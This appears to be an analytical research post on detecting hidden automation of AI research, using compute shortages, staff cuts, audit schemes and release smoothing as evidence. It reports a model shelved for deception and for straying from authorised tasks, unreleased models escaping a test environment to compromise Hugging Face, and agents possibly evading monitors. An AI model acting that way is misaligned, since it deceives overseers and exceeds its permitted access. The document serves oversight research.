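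Because the totals are so imprecise, an observer can learn more by watching what a company does when its circumstances change. For example, if limits were tight because chips were scarce, they should ease soon after a large new cluster starts running. If they stay tight, the new chips may have gone to research.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX offer a chance to try this. The first agreement covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended prospectus. Several additions were due to raise the monthly cost to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered the last of the capacity in December. An observer could record Anthropic's usage limits before that delivery and again in the weeks after.

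The observer should not wait long, because growing demand soon fills new capacity. If demand grows tenfold a year, it rises by about 21% a month, so customers would use up a 50% increase in serving capacity in roughly two months. After that, even an honest company would have tight limits again. The test can also mislead in the first weeks, because engineers may still be bringing new racks into service, or the company may have released a model that needs more compute per request.

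Easing limits doesn't prove a company innocent either, because a more efficient model can make this possible even while every new chip goes to research. A company under suspicion could also loosen its limits for a month at fairly small cost, so a change that lasts several quarters is better evidence.

### Prices

A developer's own prices are a poor test of why it is short of capacity. A company in that position can raise its prices, restrict the customers who pay least, or both. Epoch AI expects a general shortage to make output from the largest models more expensive. A higher price shows that customers want more than the developer will supply at the old price, but this is equally true if the developer has moved its chips to research.

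Rents across the whole market are more useful, because no single developer sets them. Rising rents make a general shortage plausible. If rents are falling while one developer keeps tightening its limits, the observer can ask why it does not rent more. The developer may have good reasons. The chips on offer may come in clusters that are too small, or they may arrive too late. The cheap H200s that SpaceX was advertising in November, for example, were for delivery in early 2027. The developer may also be short of money rather than chips, which the observer might be able to confirm from its accounts.

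Subscription prices can stay stable even when computing capacity is short. Epoch AI notes that the big providers have mostly kept their standard subscription prices the same and added more expensive tiers, such as a $200 monthly plan for ChatGPT. If a provider charges the same fee but allows less use, it has in effect raised its price, so an observer should calculate the price per token rather than rely on the advertised fee. The price per token can also mislead if the model has changed, because a token from a better model is worth more.

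### Sublet servers

Renting out servers seems to contradict a developer's claim that it lacks chips. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly doing this. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raises the question of whether these companies had committed to more servers than they could use. It gives the example of a well-known startup, which the brokers did not name, that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Brokers expected more companies to rent out their servers between training runs.

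Subletting chips is also evidence against research automation. A company with capable research agents could give them the idle chips at short notice, and the agents' experiments might well be worth more to the company than the rent. A developer that regularly sublets good chips between training runs probably has neither a serious shortage nor agents that can make productive use of unlimited compute.

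But companies also rent out chips they can't use well. SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic even though its own model, Grok, competed with Anthropic's. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, explains that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of mismatched chips and communication delays. Someone who saw only the lease might have concluded that SpaceX had more compute than it needed.

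A decision not to renew a lease is similarly ambiguous. SemiAnalysis reported in November that Anthropic would give up a cluster of about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX. This is weak evidence of a surplus, because the cluster would be only 2.5% of the illustrative fleet above and its chips were two generations behind the newest hardware. Faisal reports that Anthropic had recently taken over other capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought. Replacing old chips with new ones is ordinary purchasing, so an observer should look at the change in total capacity before drawing any conclusion.

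Finding no sublet servers is weak evidence of a shortage. Brokers protect their clients' names, leases may forbid subletting, and most companies probably don't sublet anyway.

### Shortages at other companies

If one developer reports a shortage while its rivals have spare chips, the cause is probably its own planning or priorities. The market is a more likely cause if all of them are short. The rationing at Google is evidence of a general shortage in mid-2026, particularly because Google designs many of its own AI chips and so depends less on Nvidia than most rivals do.

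This comparison fails if the rivals are also automating their research. If several leading developers gave more chips to research agents at the same time, capacity would be short everywhere, and each developer could cite the others' shortages as proof that it had no choice. Their statements would agree but still hide that automated research had caused the shortage.

A better comparison is with companies that do little research, such as startups that lease computing capacity from cloud firms and resell it to customers who want to run AI models. These startups don't train leading models, so their own research agents can't explain a shortage. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that they were finding it harder to line up enough capacity, and that some were buying chips for the first time. This suggests that capacity was still scarce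 for at least some buyers while rents were falling for others. It doesn't show who was using the capacity these startups couldn't get. Startups also have less bargaining power than large developers, so they may face a shortage when large developers don't.

The four checks are not independent, since falling rents, more subletting and better-supplied rivals could all follow from the same fall in demand.

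### Verified compute-allocation disclosures

A developer could settle much of the question by publishing how it divides its compute and letting an auditor check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in detail how to do this. It proposes that AI companies slow down by moving compute from research to customers and safety work, with verified disclosures of compute allocation to show whether a company has kept a promise to do so. The same disclosures would show whether a company that complains of a shortage has been shifting chips towards research.

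The company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the number of chip-hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran, and who was responsible. For a research job, the entry would also identify the code and data used, any agent that started the job, and any agents or further jobs that the job started. For customers' use of a model, the log would include the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later trained on the exchange. It would also include the text of the exchange unless the customer's terms forbid this.

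The company would then convert all chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs, mainly by whether they help make models more capable. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly to include training, experiments, data preparation, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. The company would estimate idle compute separately.

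Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented example, which is not a measurement of any company:

| Use | Example share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% |
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company might publish such a table every two weeks, with its method, an error estimate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked, so that hiding a large capabilities project there would be risky. Dean and Larsen suggest placing the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving them to financial reports or another channel where a false statement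 has more serious consequences.

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an outside auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see does what the company claims and that the company has no compute the auditor cannot see. The second task is harder, because a complete and accurate log of one set of data centres does not show whether there are others.

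Dean and Larsen list seven possible attacks on their scheme. They are especially worried that a company could use compute outside its own records or classify capabilities work as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie. A team under pressure to reduce the research figure might describe a borderline project as safety work, or pay another firm for work it would previously have done itself. Lifland adds a variant in which the company's publicly released models do research that the company then brings back inside, so the log records the research as customer use. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives.

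Today's chips give the auditor little independent evidence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a 2026 paper on monitoring AI chips, notes that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. Someone with control of the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. The auditor would therefore have to compare the company's records with evidence from elsewhere, such as power use, supplier invoices and interviews.

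For these reasons, Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. If this means 6% of all compute, an auditor could measure the illustrative fleet's research compute to within 0.12 million H100-equivalents, while the outsider's residual is accurate only to within 0.65 million. A move of 0.2 million would then probably be visible, but it could still be missed because errors in opposite directions in two successive disclosures could add up to 0.24 million.

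The 6% is a projection, not a trial result. Larsen and Dean announced the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, where they wrote that they had published it quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail". Companies may also be reluctant to allow this kind of audit. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a narrower check of how it divided its compute.

Even an accurate table would not settle the main question, which is whether people or agents did the work behind the 64% in the example. The underlying log would reveal more than the published shares because it records which agent started each research job. An auditor could use it to calculate the proportion of experiments that agents launched and track that number over time. People may have designed some of those experiments, so the number would be an upper limit on the proportion that agents chose. But it would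 be a direct measurement, and a company could publish it without describing any experiments.

Until such audits exist, an outsider can simply ask any developer that blames a shortage what share of its compute served customers in the quarter before it tightened its limits and in the quarter after. Anthropic's prospectus shows that a company can answer approximately without revealing its research methods.

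## How to test the explanation that staff cuts are about saving money

A developer whose agents take over research work may hire fewer researchers, or move the ones it has to other jobs or dismiss them. It can then say that it is saving money, restructuring or making its teams smaller. Companies often cut staff for these reasons, so the explanation is plausible. An observer can check it against the developer's spending on chips, because a company that needs to save money has reason to cut that too.

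### Two rounds of cuts at Meta

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 of the several thousand jobs in its AI division. According to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), the cuts fell on FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, and on teams working on AI products and infrastructure. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach a decision. Meta spared TBD Lab, its new unit for large language models, and kept hiring for it. It also expected most of those affected to find other jobs inside the company.

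A company whose agents had taken over research work might give the same reason, but disappointment with the older teams is a more likely cause of Meta's cuts. Axios reports that Mark Zuckerberg had worried for months that those teams weren't producing the breakthroughs Meta needed, and Meta had been hiring expensive researchers from its rivals. Saving money was not the stated aim, and Fortune (2025) notes that Meta had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year.

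In April 2026 Meta announced a second, much larger round of cuts. It would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) quotes the memo to staff, which cited efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments we're making." IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home* puts Meta's planned capital spending for the year at $125 billion to $145 billion, most of it for AI. Analysts at Evercore expected the layoffs to save about $3 billion, enough to cover roughly eight days of that spending.

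Meta was therefore cutting its payroll while spending far more on chips, as a company replacing people with AI would. But this is weak evidence that it was automating research. AI researchers are a small part of Meta's workforce, so most of the 8,000 people it cut probably did other work, and Meta moved another 7,000 employees into new AI teams the same week. Meta may have cut staff simply to show investors some restraint in a year of record spending.

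An observer can also check whether the developer is short of money. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of only $13 billion in 2025, so it would have been easy to believe that the company was cutting staff to save money. That explanation became less convincing after OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026. It would be even less convincing from Anthropic, which Mowshowitz calculates took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

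### The capital share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose a measure that compares spending on chips with spending on people:

capital share = compute costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

One test is to track compute's share of the developer's total spending, which includes pay, compute and other costs. The share stays roughly the same if the developer is saving money, because it cuts both compute and pay. The share rises if the developer is replacing researchers with agents, because it cuts pay while spending more on compute.

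Suppose a developer spends money only on research, with $8 billion a year going to compute and $2 billion to staff. The table shows what might happen the following year.

| Case | Compute | Pay | Capital share | Compute per $1 of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $8bn | $2bn | 80% | $4 |
| The company saves money | $6bn | $1.5bn | 80% | $4 |
| Agents replace staff | $12bn | $1.5bn | 89% | $8 |
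| Training runs grow, and the company closes an unsuccessful team | $12bn | $1.5bn | 89% | $8 |
| Training runs grow, with no staff cuts | $12bn | $2bn | 86% | $6 |

The capital share rises both when a company replaces staff with agents and when it closes an unsuccessful team while its training runs grow, so an observer can't use it to tell which happened. It also rises a lot without any staff cuts, because compute is already most of the budget. Chan and colleagues note that more expensive chips or wasteful use of them would also raise it. An observer can correct for chip prices by counting H100-equivalents instead of dollars.

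A steady share doesn't rule out automation either. If better software doubles the work each chip does every six months, roughly the pace Forethought estimated, the developer that cut its compute budget by a quarter could still do three times as much computing work after a year. Some of that could be work its former researchers used to do.

Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute, to separate spending on training from spending on running models internally. Outsiders rarely have such a breakdown, but they can estimate what training should cost. Epoch AI uses this formula:

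cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. At $3 an hour for a chip with the H100's peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between $240 million and $560 million. The extra $4 billion in the table would pay for 7 to 17 such runs, or one run 7 to 17 times as large.

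If the developer says it cut staff to pay for bigger training runs, an observer can look for released models trained at that scale, allowing several months between the spending and the release. Finding none would weaken the explanation but not refute it, since the company may have abandoned a run, kept the model to itself or spent the money on experiments that people designed.

### What Anthropic's accounts allow

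Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough calculation for a real company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, estimates that each worker costs about $107,000 per month, so the $1.7 billion quarterly total implies about 5,300 workers.

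If two-thirds of the compute spending went to research, research compute came to about $3.0 billion a quarter. The capital share is then 64% if the whole pay bill counts as research and 78% if only half does. That 14-point gap is wider than the 9-point rise in the table, so an outsider could easily miss a real change, even if the compute and pay figures covered the same months.

Anthropic is also a useful warning against expecting staff cuts. METR judged that AI was causing most of its acceleration, yet the company was still hiring and told investors it might spend some of the money from its share sale on recruiting or keeping staff. Its high pay per worker fits the prediction by Chan and colleagues that people become more valuable until automation is nearly complete. (It also fits an ordinary bidding war for researchers.)

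### Layoff notices, job advertisements and accounts

US employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Federal law defines this as a layoff of at least 500 people at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the site's workforce. California requires notice for layoffs of at least 50 people, regardless of their share of the workforce. State agencies publish lists of these notices, and the notices often list job titles. Since 2025, New York has asked employers whether automation contributed to the layoff.

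A company can easily keep researchers out of these notices by transferring them to product teams, which also avoids losing a group of unhappy experts to rivals. Ending a contractor's assignment does not normally count as a layoff, and neither does leaving a vacancy open. The Next Web counts Meta's second round as a reduction of 14,000 positions, but layoff notices could have covered at most the 8,000 that were filled.

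Job advertisements can reveal a hiring slowdown that involves no layoffs. An observer can save the advertisements each month and count them by role and seniority, leaving out product, sales and legal jobs. A lasting drop in openings for junior research engineers, while the company still seeks senior scientists, would fit automation better than a general hiring freeze would.

But the company controls its job advertisements. It can leave them up without hiring anyone, and several AI developers use the title "member of technical staff" for very different jobs. Employees' profiles on sites such as LinkedIn provide a partial check because the company doesn't write them. Some employees don't update their profiles, though, and a transferred researcher may keep the same title.

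Audited accounts are harder to manipulate, since a listed company that misstates them faces legal claims. Unfilled vacancies don't distort them, because an empty position costs nothing. But the accounts often combine spending on chips and salaries. 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's audited results, gives about $19 billion for research and development in 2025 without separating chips from salaries. Epoch AI could separate staff costs at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai in its spending comparison, but not at Anthropic, whose figures came from press reports about its projections for 2025.

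American accounts should soon become more useful because listed companies will have to state how much of each main expense line is employee pay, starting with financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. The first full-year figures should arrive in early 2028. A developer could still lower its reported research pay by moving researchers to a product team's budget or by replacing employees with contractors, whose fees count as a different expense. If it used contractors, an observer who treated everything except pay as compute would see a false rise in the capital share, but could avoid this error if the contractors' fees were identifiable.

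An estimate based only on cash would understate OpenAI's staff and computing costs, because the company pays staff partly in shares and has paid for some computing with credits from Microsoft.

### When companies credit AI for ordinary cuts

Companies also credit AI for job cuts that have other causes. An employer that says AI has made jobs unnecessary sounds more modern to investors than one that admits it hired too many people. An AI developer has a further reason to credit AI, since AI is the product it sells.

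In May 2026, employers cited AI more often than any other reason for US job cuts. *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* (James, 2026) reports that technology companies cut 38,242 jobs that month, although the sector also led in hiring. But *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on employment, and almost as many saw none on productivity. Both findings could be accurate, because a few large employers can account for most layoffs, but the survey makes it harder to believe that AI had replaced as many workers as employers' stated reasons suggest.

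Later rehiring is more direct evidence. IBTimes UK's *55% of Companies That Slashed Jobs for AI Now Regret It* (2026) describes employers reversing such cuts because rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved. Some of these employers may have sincerely overestimated AI instead of inventing an excuse. Either way, AI had not taken over the work, so an observer who believed the announcement would have been wrong.

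"AI layoffs" can also mean several things. *AI Layoffs Tracker* (Lee) counts cuts that companies or the press attribute to AI, whether the employer wanted to replace people with AI, pay for AI investment or respond to disruption in its market. Only replacement is relevant to research automation, and only if the people replaced did research. Meta's second round of cuts would count in the tracker as a way to pay for investment. Stated reasons can also change quickly. *AI Layoffs Reach Record Pace* (Puri, 2026) reports that by September restructuring had become a leading explanation, though AI remained a common one.

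If a developer says that agents have replaced its researchers, an observer can check whether it advertises the same jobs again within a year or spends more on contractors. Either would suggest that people are still doing the work.

### How much a fall in research staff should count

A fall in research staff should by itself barely change an observer's mind. Suppose research headcount drops by at least 10% in a year at 30% of companies that are automating their research and at 20% of companies that are not. If automating companies hide 30% of these drops and other companies hide none, the likelihood ratio for an observed drop is 1.05. If both groups hide 30%, the ratio is 1.5, which would raise an initial 20% probability that a company is automating its research to 27%.

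A narrower pattern would be stronger evidence of automation. If research pay falls, research compute rises by more than training runs and chip prices can explain, and the company neither rehires nor brings in contractors, that combination should be rare without automation. With p at 0.2, q at 0.05 and s at 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 2.8, which raises the probability of automation from 20% to 41%. Not seeing the pattern lowers it only to 18%, because most automating companies would not show the pattern either.

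These figures suit a period in which agents run experiments but people still direct the research. Once agents can also direct the research, a developer needs far fewer researchers, and p for a simple fall in headcount might rise to 0.6. The ratio would then be 2.1 if developers hid the fall no more often than before, but it would drop back to 1.05 if they hid it 65% of the time.

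## How to read a steady release schedule

A developer controls its release schedule more directly than any other external sign that it is automating its research. It alone decides when a model comes out, which version customers get and who may use it. Outsiders can partly check what a developer says about its staff against layoff notices and audited accounts, but no supplier or agency holds a record showing that a model could have come out earlier. Holding a model back is also generally legal, since none of the disclosure rules described earlier requires a developer to sell what it has built. The main drawbacks for the developer are lost sales and the risk of falling behind a rival's products.

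A developer can keep its public pace steady by delaying a model or spreading one large gain over several smaller releases.

### How much an even schedule can hide

Suppose a developer's internal progress doubles in pace but its public releases keep to the old one. After 12 months the developer has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and released 12 months' worth, so it is holding back the other 12. The public model is as good as the internal one was after six months, which puts it six months behind. More generally, if internal progress runs at k times the old pace for T months:

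Progress held back = (k − 1) × T months at the old pace

Public model's lag = (1 − 1/k) × T months

Both figures describe the same gap, but a company that wanted to make it sound small would quote the second. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the old pace was about 15.5 points a year. If progress doubled and the company smoothed its releases to match the old pace, it would be hiding about 15.5 points after a year. By comparison, the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview was about 8 points.

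A developer might instead release every model after the same delay. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that as progress speeds up, the same delay means a larger gap in ability between internal and released models. The table shows this for a delay of two months.

| Internal pace | Gap between internal and public models |
|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year (Anthropic's old pace) | 2.6 points |
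| 29 points a year (roughly its recent pace) | 4.8 points |
| 58 points a year (if the pace doubled again) | 9.7 points |

The developer could truthfully say throughout that it releases its models within two months, while the gap nearly quadrupled.

With a fixed delay, an observer can still see the acceleration, because public scores follow the same curve as internal ones, two months late. Smoothing hides it by keeping the slope of the public scores constant. Anthropic's public scores rose faster from late 2025, so the company was not smoothing its releases completely, but the gap between its internal and public scores could still have been growing.

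### The measured gap

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's graph of Anthropic's models to roughly measure that gap, comparing the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 counting the period when the public model Claude Fable was rolled back. At 29 points a year, the trend dprkay uses for such conversions, 5 points is about two months of progress. At the old pace, it would have been almost four months.

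The two months are significant because 5 points is more than half the jump to Mythos Preview. The two-month figure may also be too low, since METR dated each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, and a smaller group may have had it earlier. The index also doesn't account for how much compute companies and their customers each spend on a task. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the companies' advantage at something like 10,000 times. That is a loose guess, but even a much smaller advantage would let staff do things with a model that customers can't.

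An average also can't show whether the gap was growing. If internal models gained 29 points a year and public ones 15.5, the gap would widen by about 8 points in seven months. A gap that grew steadily from 1 point to 9 would have the same average as one that stayed at 5. An observer looking for smoothing needs the gap at several dates, which requires internal models' scores that only the company can supply.

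*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources inside the companies, who said in November that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The gap may have grown since September. But the article gives no measurement, and people who work with both models every day may describe a 5-point gap that way.

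### Three models that stayed inside

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations instead of the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. The safety explanation was slightly incomplete, since Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

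The company announced the model and published its scores after leaks had revealed that it existed. Outsiders could therefore see the jump, and the partner organisations could confirm it. By Brinton's dates, employees had been using an early version since late February, about six weeks before the announcement. The company delayed the announcement and restricted sales, but it did not smooth the jump.

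Anthropic said less about Model 2, which it had no plans to release. In its August risk report, it said staff used Model 2 and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. It described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. When Axios asked about this for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company replied that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release".

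That explanation is plausible. dprkay's conversion puts Model 2 only about three weeks of progress ahead of a public model of the same date, a gain few customers would notice. But Model 2 also wrote code and produced data for the company's research, so it was more than an experiment. An outsider can learn more from how staff used Model 2 than from its score, and Anthropic volunteered that information. The company also admitted it was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

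In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Astra came out in September. A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due to go on sale in October, but OpenAI shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems were more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

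Without the press reports, customers would have seen only one release in September, another in November and a skipped version number. They could not have told from this whether GPT-6.1 had failed its tests, had never existed or was doing research inside the company.

### Why delays look alike from outside

A developer may hold a model back because safety tests are unfinished, safeguards aren't ready or the model costs too much to serve. In each case the company has a better model than its customers do and may be using it. A company that spaces out its releases to hide faster progress would look the same from outside.

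Much of the delay before a release is ordinary work. Patel's list includes building classifiers (programs that screen what users ask for), designing the product, setting up secure access through cloud companies and dealing with lawyers. The model may also need extra training for tasks that are of no use in AI research, such as making slides. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases further. A company where people still did the research would face all of this too, so a delay of a few months is about as likely there as at a company that had automated its research (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

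An observer can learn more by comparing a company's stated reason for withholding a model with how the company treats the model internally. The reason for withholding Mythos Preview was that strangers might use it for hacking. A company can reasonably trust its own staff more than strangers, so it is consistent to use the model internally while keeping it from the public. The reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were deception and straying outside authorised tasks, which would be just as worrying in a research agent. If a developer withheld a model for those reasons but still gave it research to do, safety would explain only part of the developer's behaviour.

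Patel thinks the distinction matters less than this, because monitors too weak to catch a model helping someone build a weapon are also too weak to catch a group of agents tampering with the training of their successor. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded a related point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But some dangers do depend on how many users there are and what they intend. A company with a few thousand known users can watch them much more closely than it can watch the public.

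Companies may not watch their internal use closely. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, cites the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Safety policies have long concentrated on tests before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this approach comes from industries such as car making, where the product mainly endangers the consumer. A developer can follow such a policy and still have few limits on what its best model does in-house.

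Observers can also check whether a developer releases a model once the obstacle it cited is gone. Anthropic said in April that it would develop safeguards on its weaker Opus models so that it could eventually offer Mythos-class models widely. It now sells Fable, which Patel treats as the public counterpart of Mythos. That sequence supports the company's explanation. An observer should be more suspicious if a developer announced that its safeguards were ready and then gave a new reason for delay.

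### Rivals and lost revenue

Competition limits how long smoothing can last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Suppose a rival's public model is always as good as the developer's internal model was three months earlier. If the developer smooths its releases while its internal progress runs at double the old pace, its public model falls another half a month behind its internal one every month. After six months that lag reaches three months. From then on the rival has the better product, and the developer has to release something stronger or lose customers.

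A developer with a larger lead can smooth its releases for longer. In April, Graham expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's. By the same arithmetic, a developer with a lead of that size could smooth its releases for one to three years.

Rivals put no pressure on a developer to release its best models if they are holding back their own. Mills reports a debate within both Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Fear of misuse or regulation could lead each company to do this without colluding. An observer who compares only their public models would then see two similar, steady records and might conclude that progress was slow everywhere.

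The lost revenue is harder to estimate. If, for example, a better public model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion by 10%, withholding it for half a year would cost $3.4 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on research compute in the first half of 2026, so it already risks sums of that size on future models.

Patel expects the incentives to shift further towards withholding models. Preparing a release takes effort away from research, and each stronger model may provoke a public or government reaction, especially if it replaces office workers. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first would also value current sales less. It might still keep some of those sales. Some of Mills' sources favour products for business, science and mathematics that use the best models without giving customers direct access to them. Revenue could then keep growing even if releases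 slowed, so an observer could no longer treat strong sales as a sign that the public model was close to the internal one.

Investors don't necessarily punish a delay. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed training its next model. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the essay in which Amodei disclosed the delay also contained other news.

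### Results that reveal an unreleased model

A company can withhold a model and still publish the model's work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), adds that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mills notes that the mathematician who presented it works at Anthropic and used an unreleased version of Claude.

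Such results prove that a stronger model existed by a certain date. To judge how much stronger, an observer can give the best public model the same problems with the same kind of prompt. If it solves a similar share of them, there may be no gap. The observer has to do this quickly or choose comparable problems that are still unsolved, because later public models may have learned the published solutions in training. The company may also have used far more compute on each problem than the observer can.

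Small details in a company's publications can help date its models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, studied the labels on OpenAI's chart of how well successive models predict text. gw guesses that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same initial training. If that was the proof OpenAI announced in September, the public waited about two months for a model with that initial training. This estimate is close to the average gap at Anthropic, but it rests on an outsider's reading of one chart.

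The same chart shows how ordinary progress can look like acceleration. OpenAI's results improved abruptly around March 2026. gw attributes this to two years of human research that the company could finally apply together, after failing for most of that time to scale up its initial training. Internal progress and an honest release schedule can therefore both be uneven for reasons unrelated to automation.

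A company can hide a proof by not publishing it, but a discovery that puts other people at risk is harder to hide. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released in December 2026, says that while testing unreleased models, each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms. *AI #197* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists related appeals from three US agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A developer that kept such a discovery to itself would leave its own customers exposed, and it could hardly change its encryption without anyone noticing.

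Outsiders could not use the announcement to measure the models, because nobody can rerun a test on an unnamed algorithm. But two companies found weaknesses at about the same time, so their internal models were probably not far apart. This supports Amodei's description of the race.

Incidents can also reveal a model that its developer wants to keep secret. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills confirms that unreleased models were responsible, and Hugging Face had its own records of the incident.

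All of these results are much better evidence of a gap between internal and released models than of research automation. Developers have always had newer models in testing than on sale, so some gap exists at almost every developer. And a model that proves theorems isn't necessarily the one that chooses experiments.

### Whether a schedule can be too even

If progress is naturally uneven, a perfectly regular schedule might be suspicious. Accounting researchers have studied a similar question about company earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Almost all preferred smooth earnings, and 78% would give up some economic value to get them.

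Researchers detect this smoothing by comparing profits with something harder to adjust. Leuz, Nanda and Wysocki (2003), in *Earnings Management and Investor Protection*, compared companies in 31 countries. One of their measures was:

smoothing ratio = variability of operating profit / variability of operating cash flow

A low ratio of profit variability to cash flow variability suggests that managers have used accounting choices to even out their results. For an AI developer, public scores would replace profit and internal scores would replace cash flow. Outsiders see only the public scores, so they can't tell whether progress was really steady or the developer smoothed it.

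Smoothing isn't always meant to deceive, either. Tucker and Zarowin (2006), in *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?*, found that the share prices of companies that smoothed more contained more information about their future earnings, possibly because managers were removing temporary ups and downs. A developer might similarly release models at regular intervals because business customers need time to test each one.

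A small number of releases also makes it hard to tell whether a schedule is unusually steady. Suppose an observer compares five intervals between one developer's releases with five from an ordinary rival, and that the intervals are independent and follow a bell curve. A test that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary developers would detect only about 33% of developers whose intervals have half the rival's standard deviation. With 20 intervals from each, it would detect about 90%, but collecting them would take more than three years at one release every two months.

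Regular release schedules weaken the test further. If half of ordinary developers keep a schedule just as regular for commercial reasons, the test flags 19% of all ordinary developers. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 33/19, or about 1.7, and raises an initial 20% probability of smoothing to 30%.

The size of the advance in each release is no easier to judge, because it depends on the index used. Mythos Preview was well above trend on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates cited in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put it on trend on Epoch's public index. An index may also make progress look straighter than it is. dprkay suggests this could happen because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers then train models with those benchmarks in mind.

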